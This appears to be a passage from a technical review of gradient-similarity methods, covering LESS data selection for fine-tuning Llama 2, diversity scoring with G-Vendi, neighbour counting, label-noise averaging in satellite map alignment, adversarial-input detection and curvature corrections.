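They use cosines because inner products favoured short answers so heavily that the resulting models were worse. Cosines favour short texts too, but inner products favour them more here because each gradient is an average over an answer's tokens. If one token matches the task and the rest are unrelated to it, a four-token answer scores 25 times as high as a 100-token answer on the inner product and 5 times as high on the cosine.

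The candidates were about 270,000 instructions. The table shows scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about a passage, in several languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning problems):

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by last hidden layer | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
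| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| All the data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Across three models and these three tests, the 5% chosen by LESS beat the full dataset in five of nine cases.

One example suggests why comparing gradients might work better than comparing text. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 and hidden-layer similarity selected Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS selected an English example in which the answer also had to come from a passage. Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS matches the kind of reasoning rather than the language or topic, but they compared the selections by hand and show few of them.

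Fine-tuning the model first seems to matter. Gradients from the original Llama 2 gave an average score of 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random selection, while the full method scored 49.3. Part of this gap comes from using one checkpoint instead of four, since a single fine-tuned checkpoint gave 47.8.

Data chosen with Llama 2 also worked well for Mistral, a model from another company, but data chosen with small Pythia models did not help Llama 2. Llama 2 scored between 48.7 and 53.0 on TydiQA when trained on the Pythia selections, compared with 52.7 when trained on random data.

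### A fairer comparison

The hidden-layer method in that table used only the last token's activations, which may have made activations look worse than they are. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared LESS gradients with a weighted average of activations over all tokens and with embeddings from a separate text model. It used the same selection rule for all three, taking the closest remaining candidate for each task example in turn.

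They first tested whether training on closer candidates gives a lower loss on the task examples. For each measure, they sorted the candidates into ten groups, from closest to farthest, and trained Llama 2 on 500 examples from each group. With gradients, the loss rose steadily with distance. With activations and embeddings, the relationship was weak, and on some tasks the farthest group gave the lowest loss.

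This is good evidence that gradient similarity measures an effect on loss, as it is defined to do. But a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. Among the closest groups, the one chosen by text embeddings gave better test scores than the one chosen by gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

They then trained on between 500 and 10,000 examples. Gradients gave the lowest loss on all five tasks and the best test scores on three. Activations did best on grade-school mathematics, and random selection was competitive on programming with larger training sets. The advantage over random selection generally shrank as the number of examples grew. Activations and embeddings matched or beat gradients on test scores when the candidates came from a different collection.

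All these comparisons use equal numbers of examples, but not equal computation. LESS took 48 hours on one A100 chip to compute gradients for its 270,000 candidates, while computing activations requires no backward pass or preliminary fine-tuning. Nayak and colleagues found that a model with only 135 million weights could be used to choose data for larger ones, which reduces the computation considerably. They don't report what a developer would gain by using the saved computation to train on more examples.

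The original LESS selection rule, which keeps the candidates with the highest score on any part of the task, did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that it picks candidates close to only a few of the task examples.

### Variety without a target

LESS scores each candidate on its own, so two copies of a good example get the same high score and it keeps both. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) starts from the opposite concern and looks for variety, without knowing the target task. Its diversity score, G-Vendi, applies an existing measure called the Vendi score to gradients. We divide the table of cosines between n examples by n, take its eigenvalues λ, and compute

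exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is roughly the number of distinct examples. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical and n if they are all at right angles to one another.

For the four houses, the score is about 1 with raw gradient cosines, because all four gradients lie almost on one line. It is about 2 with curvature-corrected cosines, because the corrected gradients of the two small houses lie on one line and those of the two large houses lie on another. Opposite gradients don't count as different, so the score can miss disagreements between labels.

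To add variety to a dataset, the method clusters the gradients with K-means, has a language model write new examples based on existing ones, keeps those that fall in sparse parts of gradient space, and repeats the process. *Prismatic Synthesis* reports that datasets with high diversity by this score tended to help several different models, so the score can be computed with a small model. The result also suggests that much of the variety lies in the data rather than in how one particular model treats them.

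### Counting neighbours

Charpiat and colleagues wanted to know how many examples a network can hardly tell apart from a given one. They could count those with a gradient cosine above 0.9, say, but this means comparing every pair. Their faster estimate is the sum of the cosines with all the examples. If u(x) is the output gradient at x scaled to length 1, then

Σ u(x) · u(x′) = u(x) · Σ u(x′)

so it is enough to add up all the scaled gradients once and take one inner product per example. For 3,045 satellite image patches, this took under an hour. Comparing all 4.6 million pairs at about half a second each would have taken nearly four weeks.

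The estimate works only if few cosines are negative, which Charpiat and colleagues found to be true of output gradients. In the house model, output gradients give each house about four neighbours, counting itself. With loss gradients, two houses' gradients point each way, so the cosines cancel and the estimate for every house is about zero.

A test of the estimate used networks trained to reproduce a sine wave from 2,048 points. As the wave's frequency f increased, the number of neighbours fell in proportion to 1/f. This makes sense because the network must distinguish points that are closer together to reproduce a higher-frequency wave. Points where the curve bent sharply also had fewer neighbours.

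A low count suggests that the network could memorise an example's label without affecting others. A high count among examples with very different labels suggests that the network can't separate them. Counts are harder to compare between networks. In the map experiment below, every tested patch had more neighbours in one of three networks than in the other two, possibly because that network's training hadn't fully converged.

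### How a network can learn from misaligned maps

The satellite patches came from Charpiat and colleagues' attempt to explain a puzzling result. They had trained networks to align building outlines with satellite images, using maps that were themselves misaligned. They used the trained network to correct the maps, then trained again on the corrected maps. Over three rounds, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. Adding more noise to the original maps gave about the same result, so the network wasn't relying on a few well-aligned maps.

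Their explanation is averaging. If the same image appears n times with independent errors in its labels, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average label, and its error is typically smaller by a factor of √n. Real images are never identical, so they replace exact copies with neighbours. At the end of training, the residuals weighted by similarity to any example cancel out. The weighted average of the predictions around example i therefore equals the weighted average of the labels. Splitting each label into a true value y and an error ε gives

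ŷᵢ − avg(y) = avg(ε) + ŷᵢ − avg(ŷ)

where ŷ is a prediction and every average uses the similarities to i as weights. The more neighbours share the weight, the smaller avg(ε) becomes.

Charpiat and colleagues estimated that averaging shrinks the label errors to 2% of their size, which would reduce an 18-pixel error to less than 0.4 pixels. The other term, the gap between a prediction and the average prediction around it, averaged 4.4 pixels, which they note is close to the final error of 3.5 pixels.

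The general explanation is convincing, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A factor of 0.02 corresponds to about 2,500 equally similar patches. If that factor comes from the sample of 3,045, the network treats nearly all of them as neighbours, and avg(y) is close to the average over the whole sample. The equation then gives little information about whether the network aligns a particular patch correctly. A factor of 0.02 also doesn't explain why the error fell gradually over three rounds instead of almost vanishing after one. Averaging can't remove an error that similar patches share, such as a whole district shifted in the same direction.

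### Inputs unlike the training data

A model's prediction may be untrustworthy when the input has no close neighbours. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) used this idea to detect adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Their highest gradient cosine with any training point was usually lower than that of normal inputs. A detector based on the cosines separated the two almost perfectly when the attacker didn't know about it. Against attackers who did, it scored 87–96% on handwritten digits but only 50–59% on small photographs (50% is chance).

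### Where the curvature correction pays

The best evidence for the curvature correction comes from tracing what a language model learned back to its training texts, where K-FAC and EK-FAC did better than raw gradient similarity. The evidence is weaker for finding bad labels, choosing examples and counting neighbours.

The correction made a small difference in choosing fine-tuning data. Xia and colleagues compared plain gradients with Adam's steps, which include a partial, diagonal correction, using cosines for both. The average score was 50.5 with Adam's steps, 49.7 with plain gradients and 46.0 with random selection, so most of the gain came from using gradients at all. The extra 0.8 points are little more than the variation between repeated runs in their main experiments, and plain gradients did slightly better on TydiQA. A fuller correction might do more, but they didn't test one.

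Khanna and colleagues say that leaving out the Fisher matrix made their method worse at finding bad labels, but they give no figures. In tests by Dang and colleagues, the influence function did better than the raw inner product in four of six settings and worse in two. They applied the influence function only to the last layer and used LiSSA, which may have stopped too early. The activation cosine beat the influence function in five of the six settings with much less computation, so it makes sense to start with activations when checking labels.

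Dhaliwal and Shintre found that, for adversarial inputs, multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian hardly changed its direction, with an average cosine of 0.9998 between the gradients before and after. They took this as a reason to leave it out. But a network's curvature normally varies enormously between directions, so the change was more likely small because of strong damping or an unfinished approximation. The check therefore doesn't show that an accurate correction would make no difference.

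Charpiat and colleagues count neighbours without any correction, and the sine-wave test suggests that relative counts can still be meaningful. But their counts depend on the scale of the weights, and they didn't test whether correcting for curvature would change which examples have the most neighbours.
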